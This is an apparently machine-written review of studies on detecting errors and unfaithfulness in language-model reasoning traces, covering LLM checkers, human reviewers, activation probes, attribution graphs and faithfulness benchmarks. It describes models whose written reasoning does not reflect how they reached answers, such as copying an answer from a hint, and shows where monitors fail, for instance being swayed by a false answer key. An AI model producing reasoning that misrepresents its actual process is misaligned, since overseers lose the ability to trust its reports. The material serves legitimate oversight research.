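The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed traces flagged and the share of sound traces passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages for the eight checkers.

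| | No answer | Unverified answer | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.712 | 0.796 |
| Share of flawed traces with the first false step located | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.379 |

Without the answer, Fable 5 had the highest balanced accuracy, at 0.844, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.795. None of the others scored above 0.65. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 97% of the flawed traces but also flagged 92% of the sound ones, so it scored only 0.525.

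The certified answer seems to help a great deal, but the benefit depends on the type of trace. The published figures imply these average rates:

| Type of trace | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (83) | 65% | 95% |
| Right answer, false step (24) | 52% | 44% |
| Right answer, no false step (130) | 35% | 24% |

Checkers could tell that a trace contained an error if its answer differed from the certified one. A matching answer gave them no information about the reasoning, but it made them more willing to pass the trace, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The fall from 52% to 44% could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −19.6 to +3.0 percentage points. There is no evidence that the certified answer helped with these 24 traces.

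A program that contains no physics can score even higher by flagging a trace only when its final answer differs from the certified one. It catches 83 of the 107 flawed traces (77.6%) and passes all 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy is (0.776 + 1)/2, or 0.888, although it misses all 24 flawed traces with right answers and can't locate an error in any trace. When a checker is given the certified answer, its score should be compared with this program's score as well as with 0.5.

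With the certified answer, checkers also missed fewer flawed traces (17% instead of 38%), but they more often flagged a step after the first false one (35% instead of 21%). This would happen if they worked backward from the answer, although the experiment can't show that they did. In the gas trace, such a checker might flag the final temperature of 227 K instead of the ratio of 7/5 that caused it.

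Checkers located the first false step most often, in 41.8% of flawed traces, when they first judged the trace without the certified answer and could revise their verdict after seeing it. After seeing the answer, they newly flagged 94% of the wrong-answer traces they had passed, but only 18% of the right-answer traces with a false step. They also withdrew some correct flags.

In another test, the checkers read one step at a time without seeing later steps, as they would when monitoring a model while it wrote. They located the first false step in only 19.6% of flawed traces. They also had to judge every step separately, so not seeing later steps may not explain the whole difference between the tests.

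### Swapping the certified answer

The researchers kept each trace the same and changed only the answer labeled as correct in the prompt, to rule out the possibility that errors behind right answers are harder to find than errors behind wrong ones. They ran this test on seven of the eight checkers.

In the first test, 82 traces with wrong answers each had that wrong answer certified as correct. The share of traces flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the true answer was certified, and 39 points lower than when no answer was given.

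Checkers even passed traces whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a checker had located the first false step exactly without being given an answer. Checkers passed the trace in 2 of these cases when given the true certified answer and in 98 when given the false one. The false certificate also affected strong checkers. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer traces when given no answer and 19% when given the false certificate, and Gemini's rate fell from 84% to 27%.

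The researchers then took 50 sound traces and certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. As a result, the share of traces that the checker flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the checker marked an intermediate step as wrong instead of the conclusion, although the labelers had found no errors in any step.

Answer keys often contain errors, though it is reasonable to trust a certified answer from a reliable source. If a key for the free-expansion problem wrongly gave 189 K, a trace that misapplied the piston formula would match it, and these results suggest that many checkers would pass the trace.

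### What the 24 false steps did

Yeadon and colleagues classified the false step in each of the 24 right-answer traces by its role in the solution. The percentages in the table are averages across the eight checkers.

| Role of the false step | Traces | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later repaired, or part of an exploratory attempt | 8 | 45% | 36% |
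| Side claim | 7 | 45% | 38% |
| Calculation error that did not affect the result | 7 | 57% | 55% |
| Part of the argument for the answer | 2 | 88% | 56% |

One of the repaired errors came from a problem about quantum channels, which describe how a quantum system changes. The model had to find the largest possible value of a quantity called the Choi rank. It claimed that the rank was 1 for one kind of channel, but several steps later it calculated the correct value, *d*, and used it to reach the answer.

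In one problem, a wave passes through a slab whose properties change over time. The model wrongly assumed, in a side claim, that the transmitted wave has a single fixed wavelength. This error affects the wave's phase, but the question asked only for its amplitude, which the model got right.

In one of the calculation errors, the model included the same extra factor in each of two parts of a formula. The factor could only be 1 or −1, so the two copies multiplied to 1 and the final expression was correct.

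In only two traces, the argument for the answer depended on the false step. In one, the question was about how a mute changes a model of a violin. A mute adds mass to the bridge, which holds up the strings. The language model had to identify which group of parameters changes and whether the last one in the group goes up or down. The correct group was (μ, *a*₂, *f*₂), so the last parameter was the resonance frequency *f*₂. The language model answered "down" because a different parameter, the amplitude *a*₂, decreases. The answer was still right because added mass also lowers the resonance frequency.

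The other question came from Kaluza–Klein theory, which adds extra dimensions to space. Vibrations in those dimensions appear as particles with different masses, which are determined by numbers called eigenvalues. The question asked how many eigenvalues for one type of particle are below 14. The model wrongly claimed that every nonzero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice, and it used a wrong frequency to estimate them. The first two nonzero eigenvalues are different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the model's count of three, including the zero eigenvalue, was correct.

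A wrong argument could reach the right answer to both questions, because one has only two possible directions and many different sets of eigenvalues give the other's count of three. The piston question would have the same problem if it asked only whether the gas gets colder, since a model that used 7/5 would still correctly answer yes.

### Finding an error and showing that it matters

By this classification, 22 of the 24 false steps did not affect the right answer. A checker that flags one of them has found a real error, but correcting it would not change the answer. Finding an error is therefore a separate task from showing that the answer depends on it.

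Yeadon and colleagues judged the role of each false step by reading the traces rather than editing them. Editing can also mislead when the answer is already right, because the repair test only works if the corrected claim implies a different answer from the false one. If the question is only whether the gas gets colder, ratios of 7/5 and 5/3 both imply yes, so correcting the ratio won't change the answer even if the model used it.

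One solution is to change the question so that the true and false claims lead to different answers. In the Kaluza–Klein problem, the limit could be 11.82 instead of 14. The correct count would then be two, for the eigenvalues 0 and 11.79. A model that still used the false claim that nonzero eigenvalues come in equal pairs could get one or three, but not two.

### Higher estimates for small models

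The 16% figure comes from strong models and a small set of hard physics questions. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, reports much higher rates for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, 50–69% of their right answers came with flawed reasoning, compared with 46–61% on science questions.

These rates can't be compared directly with the 16% because they use a different definition of a flawed trace. Three language models scored each step as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong), and a trace counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. A trace with one wrong step and four correct ones therefore passes with an average of 0.8, but a trace with one wrong step and three correct ones averages 0.75 and counts as flawed.

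Advani also didn't test whether the models used the flawed steps. In one example, a model calculates 15% of 80 by writing 80 × 0.2 = 12. The answer is right, but 80 × 0.2 is 16. This looks like a silent correction, and the false step probably didn't produce the right answer. Pham and colleagues describe a similar case in which a model ignored a supplied document and used a remembered fact that happened to lead to the right answer.

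### How often a flag is right

As in the LSR-Ben example, flags are less reliable when fewer traces are flawed. Let *p* be the share of traces that are flawed, *s* the share of flawed traces that the checker flags, and *t* the share of sound traces that it passes. Then the share of flags that are right is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*))

The best checker that wasn't given the answer, Fable 5, had *s* = 0.726 and *t* = 0.961. About 45% of the traces in the study were flawed. The table compares this rate with a rate of 5%, assuming 1,000 traces and the same checker.

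| | 45% flawed | 5% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces flagged | 327 | 36 |
| Sound traces flagged | 21 | 37 |
| Share of flags that are right | 94% | about 50% |
| Flawed traces passed | 123 | 14 |

The calculation assumes the checker catches the same share of errors in both settings. This may not hold if most of the answers in the second setting are right, because the checkers on average caught fewer errors in reasoning that led to right answers.

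A checker may also correctly flag a trace as flawed but point to the wrong step. Without seeing the answer, the eight checkers flagged an average of 62% of the flawed traces but located the first false step in only 26%.

### How well people find errors

People are good at noticing planted errors in short, simple traces. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 participants in university classes and showed them solutions to school mathematics, logic problems and questions that combine several facts. GPT-5 wrote the solutions in six formats, and the researchers planted one error in some of the solutions.

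| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Right step, among those who named one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96% | 13% | 60% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 92% | 8% | 95% |
| Several sampled solutions | 93% | 13% | 73% |
| Plan, then solution | 96% | 19% | 57% |
| Series of smaller questions | 92% | 21% | 90% |
| General template, then solution | 96% | 17% | 52% |

Participants raised the fewest false alarms and located errors best with plain step-by-step reasoning, although more of them preferred the format with a plan. Most of these percentages are based on only 20 to 30 judgments. The study counted "I cannot determine" as flagging an error, which may make detection look slightly better than it was. Of the 21 judgments that located the error in the plain format, only 10 also identified its type.

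In an earlier study, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates check solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Students who read plain text gave the right verdict 73.5% of the time and found the wrong step 66.1% of the time. With an interactive diagram of the steps, the figures were 85.6% and 85.2%. The figures for finding the wrong step are more informative, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were flawed, and a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% on verdicts.

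Neither study used physics, where readers also need to know the subject. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (2026), Borse, Bralin and colleagues asked 24 groups of physics students to evaluate a solution by OpenAI's o4-mini to a problem about a ball rolling inside a spinning bowl. The problem required a graph of the ball's height, but the model skipped the numerical calculation and described only the curve's general shape.

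Fifteen of the groups had prepared by solving a related problem. Many accepted the solution largely because it looked polished, and several others objected to it because of their own misconceptions. The other nine had practiced by critiquing an AI solution with guiding questions, and several of them noticed the missing calculation. The study doesn't give exact counts, so it can't show how much the practice helped.

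Students can also doubt correct solutions. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), 20 students read correct AI solutions, and none accepted theirs as valid on first reading. One student explained that this was because the solution skipped steps that seemed important, not because it seemed wrong.

Judging which steps matter is harder still. Participants in Lim and colleagues' study often disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.11–0.37 out of 1, depending on the format.

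Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a reasoning trace affects a later one. They deleted single sentences from traces by DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They then asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences would change the later sentence's meaning if deleted. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on the 25 questions where at least half chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

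This doesn't show that readers are equally bad at recognizing which steps an answer depends on. In one question, the correct choice was the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting it changed what the model wrote a few sentences later, but the researchers didn't measure whether it changed the final answer.

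## Looking for signs of error inside the model

A checker with access to a model's internals can examine what the model computed while writing a trace, as well as the text itself. If that computation differs when a step is false, the checker might detect the error without knowing the right answer.

Researchers have tried three kinds of internal signal: the model's uncertainty about its next words, a probe trained on its activations, and a graph of how its internal features influence each other during a step.

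### Activations, features and a common score

A model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called activations, that changes from layer to layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. Individual activations can be hard to interpret, so researchers look for *features*, which are patterns of activations that tend to appear with something recognizable in the text, such as multiplication.

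Most of the studies below report the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUROC, which is the chance that a checker gives a randomly chosen error a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound case. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect checker scores 100%. Hegde's figure of 74.1% for the arithmetic detector is an AUROC.

### Uncertainty about the next word

Before writing each piece of text, a model assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. *Entropy* measures how spread out these probabilities are:

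*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Suppose a model is about to write helium's heat-capacity ratio, and each value is a single piece of text. If the correct value, 5/3, and a false value, 7/5, each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If 7/5 has a probability of 0.99 and 5/3 has 0.01, the entropy is 0.06. The model is almost certain to write the false value in the second case, but a check for high entropy would miss the error.

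In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether entropy behaves differently at a false step. They had five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters process solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked the first false step. For each step, they averaged the entropy over its tokens and calculated how far this average had fallen since the previous step. They expected a smaller fall at false steps. The measure's AUROC for distinguishing first false steps from correct ones was 49–53%, which is practically chance.

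Averaging may hide the signal, because uncertainty about one number barely raises the average for a sentence of otherwise routine words. All five models also processed the same solutions, so the entropy mostly reflects the uncertainty of a model processing an existing solution, not that of the model that made the mistake.

Entropy was more informative over whole traces. On average, it ended lower in correct traces than in incorrect ones, although it fell only slightly for two of the models on some problems. High entropy near the end might therefore indicate that a trace is wrong, but it would not show which step to correct.

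### Probes that predict a wrong answer

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p*(error) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes like this on 100 mathematics problems to predict whether a trace would end in a wrong answer. The probe for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters had an AUROC of 95% on 200 other problems, compared with 67% for asking the model how confident it was. Probes for four other models scored 72–85% on new problems.

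In another test on the 3-billion-parameter model, a probe scored 79% from the first step alone, while a classifier given only the words of that step scored 59%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors and hide them. But the activations may instead reflect how hard the problem is, which could show at the first step, before the model has made any mistake.

Another of their experiments supports this simpler explanation. They had the model solve each problem 12 times and chose the trace the probe scored as least likely to be wrong. This gave the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random trace and 75% for a majority vote. All 12 traces come from the same problem, so a probe that mostly measures difficulty can't help much to choose among them. In four models, wrong traces did score higher on average than right ones for the same problem, but only 13–24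 problems per model had traces of both kinds.

The signal was also of little use for correcting errors. Pushing the activations away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Blending in activations from a correct trace in equal parts reduced the small model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

A probe's score also means little without a comparison with simpler methods. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two Qwen3 models solving hard mathematics problems. The probes predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 81%. A classifier that used only eleven properties of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 77–78%.

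They also tried to find the step that ruined each trace. They defined it as the step after which the model's chance of success stayed at 10% or less, which they estimated by having the model continue from many points in the trace. This step usually came about 70–75% of the way through, so they compared their probes with a rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. With the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. An average of five probes did beat it in one of two training setups, so the activations may contain some information about the step's location.

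This result doesn't quite test whether a probe can find false steps, because a model can recover from a false step and go wrong later. The labels were also noisy, since some came from as few as four continuations per point. Even so, a probe that predicts wrong answers well may be little help to someone who needs to know which step to fix.

Some probes score single steps directly. *ReProbe* (2025) describes one with fewer than 10 million parameters, so it takes far less compute to run than a typical process reward model. It learns from labels from either a larger model or the model it monitors. Labels from the monitored model could contain that model's own errors.

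Probes may also fail on new kinds of questions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors tuned on one dataset did no better than chance on another. Written reasoning can make detection harder too. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026), detectors applied to the same Qwen3-8B answers sometimes did worse when a reasoning trace came before the answer.

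### Tracing the computation behind a step

A probe's score doesn't show what went wrong in the computation. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, using a method they call circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV). Like CIE-Scorer, CRV traces influence between features, but it is meant to judge whether a step is correct, not whether it is faithful.

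The method relies on *transcoders*. Each layer of a language model contains a block of calculations, called an MLP, that is hard to interpret. Researchers train a transcoder to produce nearly the same output as the MLP from the same input, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Here, each transcoder has 131,072 features, and at most 128 can be active for any piece of text.

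CRV has four stages, which the researchers applied to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

1. Replace the MLP in every layer with a transcoder.
2. At the end of each reasoning step, trace backward from the model's output to the features and input words that influenced it. The result is an *attribution graph*, whose links show how strongly one item influenced another.
3. Keep the most influential part of the graph and describe it in numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly they are active and how densely they are connected.
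4. Give these numbers to a classifier, which predicts whether the step is correct.

The classifier learns from the graph's shape and the strength of its activity, but doesn't receive the meaning of any feature. It could detect that an unusual computation produced a value, but not that the value was 7/5 when it should have been 5/3.

The researchers tested CRV on logical expressions made up of "true" and "false", on arithmetic expressions, and on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. A larger Llama model labeled the steps, and on the first two tasks each label also had to match a program's. The researchers discarded everything after the first false step. The table gives AUROC scores.

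| Task | Share of steps that are false | CRV | Best other method | Ordinary probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 53–54% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 54% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% | 56% |

CRV was the best method on all three tasks, and the second-best method on each used only the model's output scores. The ordinary probes were barely better than chance, although Yuan and colleagues' probes predicted wrong final answers well. The models and problems differ between the studies, but judging a single step seems harder than judging a whole trace.

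These tasks test logic, arithmetic and an understanding of simple stories rather than scientific facts, so the results don't show whether CRV could detect a wrong constant or a misapplied law.

The GSM8K result is also too weak for practical use. To catch 95% of the false steps, CRV would have to flag 79.6% of the sound ones. In 1,000 steps, it would flag about 63 of the 66 false steps and about 744 of the 934 sound ones.

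On GSM8K, a graph from just before the model wrote the step worked as well as one from the end of the step, with an AUROC of 70.3%. Some of the signal may therefore reflect how hard the next step is, as with the probes. On arithmetic, using the graph from the end of the step raised the score from 86.0% to 92.5%, which suggests that this later graph contains evidence of the error itself.

### Transfer, two repairs and the cost

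A classifier trained on one task did poorly on the others:

| Trained on | AUROC on arithmetic | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 90.5% | 70.6% |

Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it sees examples of each. But even tasks as similar as arithmetic expressions and arithmetic word problems left different patterns in the graph, so a checker for chemistry or biology would probably need labeled errors from that subject.

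Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct two errors. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early, added 7 and got 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the researchers used the graph to find a feature in the last layer that was strongly associated with multiplying. They set this feature to zero and had the model write the step again. This time it added 14 and 7 to get 21, then multiplied by 7 and got the correct answer, 147.

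In the other case, they strengthened a feature that was too weak. These repairs are evidence that the altered features helped cause the errors, but two examples are too few to tell how often the method works. The researchers call the first repair a proof of concept, not a general solution.

CRV requires a lot of computation. The researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer, on 32 Nvidia H200 chips, and the program has to build a new graph for every step it checks. They consider this too much computation for routine use and present CRV as a tool for studying how models fail. For arithmetic, a program that recomputes the equations needs much less computation.

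### The argument about settled false beliefs

There is a more basic reason to doubt that internal signals can find false science. Suppose a model has learned that helium's heat-capacity ratio is 7/5, and uses this value as it would any other fact. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model learns whatever patterns its training text contains, and training on text doesn't mark each claim as true or false.
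2. When a model uses something it has learned, it recalls and applies a false claim in the same way as a true one.
3. An internal signal depends only on what happens inside the model, not on the properties of helium.
4. A settled false belief should therefore produce much the same signal as a true one.
5. A guess or a slip involves something different, such as weak recall or an operation at the wrong moment, and this difference can show up in the signal.

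If this is right, internal signals should catch guesses and slips better than settled false beliefs. The second premise is the easiest to doubt. Even if a model has learned 7/5, its training data may also contain 5/3 many times, and it may have learned other facts about helium that conflict with 7/5. Using the false value could then produce a conflict that a probe can detect.

### Tests on short factual questions

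*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument with 12,293 simple prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might wrongly complete this with "Chicago", a city it has learned to associate with Obama. For an obscure person, it might name a city it has not learned to associate with them.

The researchers separated these two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt. They counted an error as based on a learned association if the block changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer. For Llama-3-8B, the best probe's AUROC for distinguishing errors from correct answers was 93% when the errors were not based on a learned association, but only 69% when they were. For a Mistral model, the figures were 92% and 63%.

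The argument predicts this similarity, although the sorting method accounts for some of it. The method selects errors in which information flows from the name as strongly as in correct answers, so those errors are bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found similarities in other parts of the computation. The prompts cover general facts rather than science.

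Errors based on a learned association were also more common for well-known subjects, making up about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects and about 1% on the least popular. Helium is well known, so a signal that detects unfamiliar subjects would be unlikely to expose a false claim about helium.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test on science questions. They used SciQ, a set of short-answer science questions, and sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. If all 15 meant the same as the original answer, they counted the error as consistent. The table shows AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

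| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 81.9% | 63.3% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 76.3% | 62.5% |
| Semantic entropy | 88.2% | 46.1% |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 92.5% | 79.2% |

*Semantic entropy* samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. It is bound to fail on consistent errors because, by definition, all the samples agree. The probe's result is more informative. The probe lost 13 points on these errors but stayed well above chance, and probes for three other models scored 75–83% on consistent errors and 86–89% on other errors.

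The argument therefore seems right about which errors are harder to detect, but too strong if it implies that settled errors leave no signal. Part of the remaining signal could come from the kind of question, since some topics produce more errors than others. SciQ answers are also short and include no written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't test whether false steps in a reasoning trace can be detected.

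The PULSE results on medical cases come closer to such a test. They suggest that the PULSE probe detects some factual errors in written reasoning, but the experiment didn't separate guesses from settled beliefs.

### False beliefs that researchers created

Researchers can also give a model a false belief and then check what its activations look like. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this by training Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true. They tested 24 claims in this way, one at a time, ranging from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. (Gravity actually weakens with the square of the distance.)

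They then applied a *truth probe* they had trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. For most of the claims, the probe classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false, though it did so less often for the most blatant falsehoods. In a similar experiment, more reasoning before the answer barely changed how often Qwen3-32B stated the implanted claims.

A stricter probe did better. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and trained the probe on examples that included implanted falsehoods. It detected most of the false facts it had not seen in training, but missed the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events. Most implanted falsehoods therefore left some mark, but it may come from the invented documents used to implant them, which contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages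 do. Building such a probe for natural errors would also require knowing many of the model's false beliefs beforehand.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar effect for models trained to accept any claim inside a special tag. When a false claim appeared in the tag, an internal measure of falsity was near zero in these models but much higher in the original model, which rejected the same claim.

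These results fit the view in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) that truth probes may measure what a model believes rather than what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Either way, a probe would tend to label a false claim as true if the model has learned it thoroughly.

### When the model has the right fact but doesn't use it

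One reply to the argument is that many false steps come from the model failing to use a correct fact it has, rather than from settled beliefs. In the gravity experiment, for example, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated it.

Internal signals might catch such failures. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports directions in a model's activations that distinguish, before it answers, facts it will recall correctly from those it will get wrong. The misplaced multiplication that CRV caught is another example, since the model usually follows the order of operations in such expressions.

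The free-expansion mistake could also be this kind of failure, if the model can explain when the piston formula holds but still uses it where it doesn't. A truth probe applied to one sentence at a time could easily miss this, and so could looking up each sentence. To reveal the mistake, a signal inside the model would have to reflect the mismatch between the law and the situation, and none of these experiments tested for that.

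The reply limits the argument but doesn't refute it. The usefulness of internal signals depends on what share of a model's errors are settled beliefs, and that share may be growing. Tan and colleagues found that larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors on SciQ, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for today's leading models. A consistent error also isn't always a settled belief. The gravity model might give the same wrong answer to a physics problem every time and still classify the law as false.

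To find out whether a model has the right fact, an experimenter can ask for it in several ways. If the model writes 7/5 in the gas problem but rejects the sentence "Helium has a heat-capacity ratio of 7/5", it has the knowledge to correct the step. If it accepts 7/5 every time, its own activations are unlikely to reveal the mistake, and a different model may be more useful. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error on a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer and added a probe on the second model's activations. For consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, this raised the AUROC from 79.2% to 86.6%. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination did not use the smaller model's activations.

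## Whether faithfulness and correctness can be assessed separately

The case for assessing faithfulness and correctness separately rests on three premises:

1. Faithfulness is a relation between the text and the model, while correctness is a relation between the text and the world.
2. Either can change while the other stays the same.
3. Researchers can test for each without knowing the result of the other test.

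If all three premises hold, a physicist can judge the science in a trace without knowing anything about language models, and an experimenter can measure whether the model used it without knowing physics. The four gas traces support the first two premises, since the ratio for helium doesn't depend on what any model computes, but the third is the hardest to satisfy in practice.

### Definitions that include correctness

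Faithfulness and correctness overlap when a sentence is about the model's own reasoning. If a model writes "I checked this by a second method" but made no such check, the sentence is both incorrect and unfaithful. The overlap disappears if correctness covers only claims about the problem, the science and the mathematics.

A more common difficulty is that some researchers define faithfulness partly by correctness. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, call reasoning unfaithful if incorrect reasoning leads to a correct answer, or correct reasoning to an incorrect one. They checked 300 traces from Llama-3.1-8B by hand, 50 from each of six datasets. In 27 traces the reasoning was incorrect but the answer was correct, and in one the reasoning was correct but the answer was not. Two datasets of logic problems accounted for 24 of the 27.

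This rule flags the gas trace in which the text has 7/5 and the answer is 189 K. It does not flag the trace in which the text has 5/3 and the 189 K was copied from a hint, because the text and the answer are both right. A mismatch between text and answer is reasonable evidence that the answer came from somewhere else. But if unfaithfulness is defined as that mismatch, the rule can't be used to test whether faithful reasoning is more often correct, because the definition already settles part of that question.

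In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 39 models 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. Claude Opus 5 judged whether each correct answer followed from the derivation, with instructions to count two errors that cancel each other as unfaithful. On average, 7.2% of a model's correct answers did not follow from the derivation.

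The piston problem shows why that is a doubtful rule. The final temperature is

T₂ = T₁ × (V₁/V₂)^(γ−1)

Suppose a model writes that V₁/V₂ is 2, when it is 1/2, and also gives the exponent the wrong sign. The two errors cancel, so it calculates 300 × 2^(−2/3) and gets 189 K, the right answer. Correcting only one error would give 476 K. The answer therefore depends on both false statements, and the text may describe exactly what the model did. Under the judge's rule the trace is still unfaithful, although its real fault is that the physics is wrong.

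Liu and colleagues also report that stronger models are more faithful, with rates of unfaithfulness near zero for several of the best and roughly 20–40% for the Llama models. Since the rule counts some false steps as unfaithful, part of this trend may be due to stronger models making fewer mistakes. The faithfulness labels are also less certain than the correctness labels. On a sample of 60 responses, the judge agreed with three human experts 98% of the time about correctness and 73% about faithfulness.

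### Whether the answer follows from the text

The judge in that study mostly measured a third property, whether the answer follows from the text. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 had to derive a quantity called the central charge as a function of a parameter λ. The expression it wrote simplifies to 2 for every value of λ. The model then mentioned "careful sign tracking" and reported −12λ² + 12λ − 2, which is correct. A reader can see, without running the model again, that the answer didn't come from the displayed expression.

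In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) calls this property *reasoning consistency* and explicitly separates it from both faithfulness and correctness. It is a relation between parts of the text, so a checker can assess it in old transcripts that nobody can edit and rerun. Santano lists six ways it can fail, including reasoning whose conclusion differs from the answer that follows, reasoning that contradicts itself, and reasoning too thin to have produced the answer.

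Santano had Claude Opus 4.6 look for these failures in transcripts from safety tests of three models. The share of inconsistent transcripts ranged from 0% to 26%, depending on the model and the test. The 26% was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developer shows only a summary of the reasoning, so the missing text could explain some of the apparent gaps. In a trial on 60 labeled transcripts, the scanner never correctly identified reasoning that contradicted itself.

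Checking a trace for consistency can't replace measuring its faithfulness or its correctness. The trace that uses 7/5 to reach 227 K is consistent, and so is the one that writes 5/3 but copies its answer from a hint.

### RFEval

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence that faithfulness and accuracy vary separately. It defines faithfulness by two conditions, both of which use the *stance* of a piece of text, meaning the answer that the text supports. Neither condition refers to the correct answer.

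- *Stance consistency* means that the reasoning, any explanation and the final answer all support the same answer, or that the text identifies what was wrong before it changes its stance.
- *Causal influence* means that inserting reasoning for a different answer changes the stance of either the model's further reasoning or its final answer.

Let *o* be the model's original output and *o′* its output after the insertion. The score is

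RF = 1 if χ(*o*) = 1, χ(*o′*) = 1 and κ(*o*, *o′*) = 1, and otherwise 0

Here χ is 1 for a consistent output and κ is 1 if the insertion had an influence.

OpenAI's o3 wrote the reasoning to insert. Each piece contained a subtle flaw and led to a particular wrong answer. GPT-5 then screened the results, leaving 7,186 of 8,499 problems in seven areas: code, mathematics, logic, tables, biomedical abstracts, law and the review of scientific papers. Han and colleagues tested twelve open models on these problems. They used o3 again to identify the stances, and its judgments closely matched those of eight graduate students.

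By this measure, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. The share of faithful outputs ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. By subject, it ranged from 24% in code to 70% in law, and was 28% in mathematics.

Most of the failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, in which the model abandoned the inserted argument or its own new conclusion without explaining why. The models' original outputs were seldom inconsistent. Lack of influence was a secondary cause of failure, so the 49.7% doesn't mean that half of all answers are independent of the written reasoning.

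Han and colleagues call some outputs "faithfully wrong". If the inserted reasoning gives helium's heat capacity ratio as 7/5 and the model continues coherently to 227 K, the output counts as faithful even though the ratio is wrong. A model can also be correct but unfaithful, for example when it drops the 7/5 without comment and answers 189 K.

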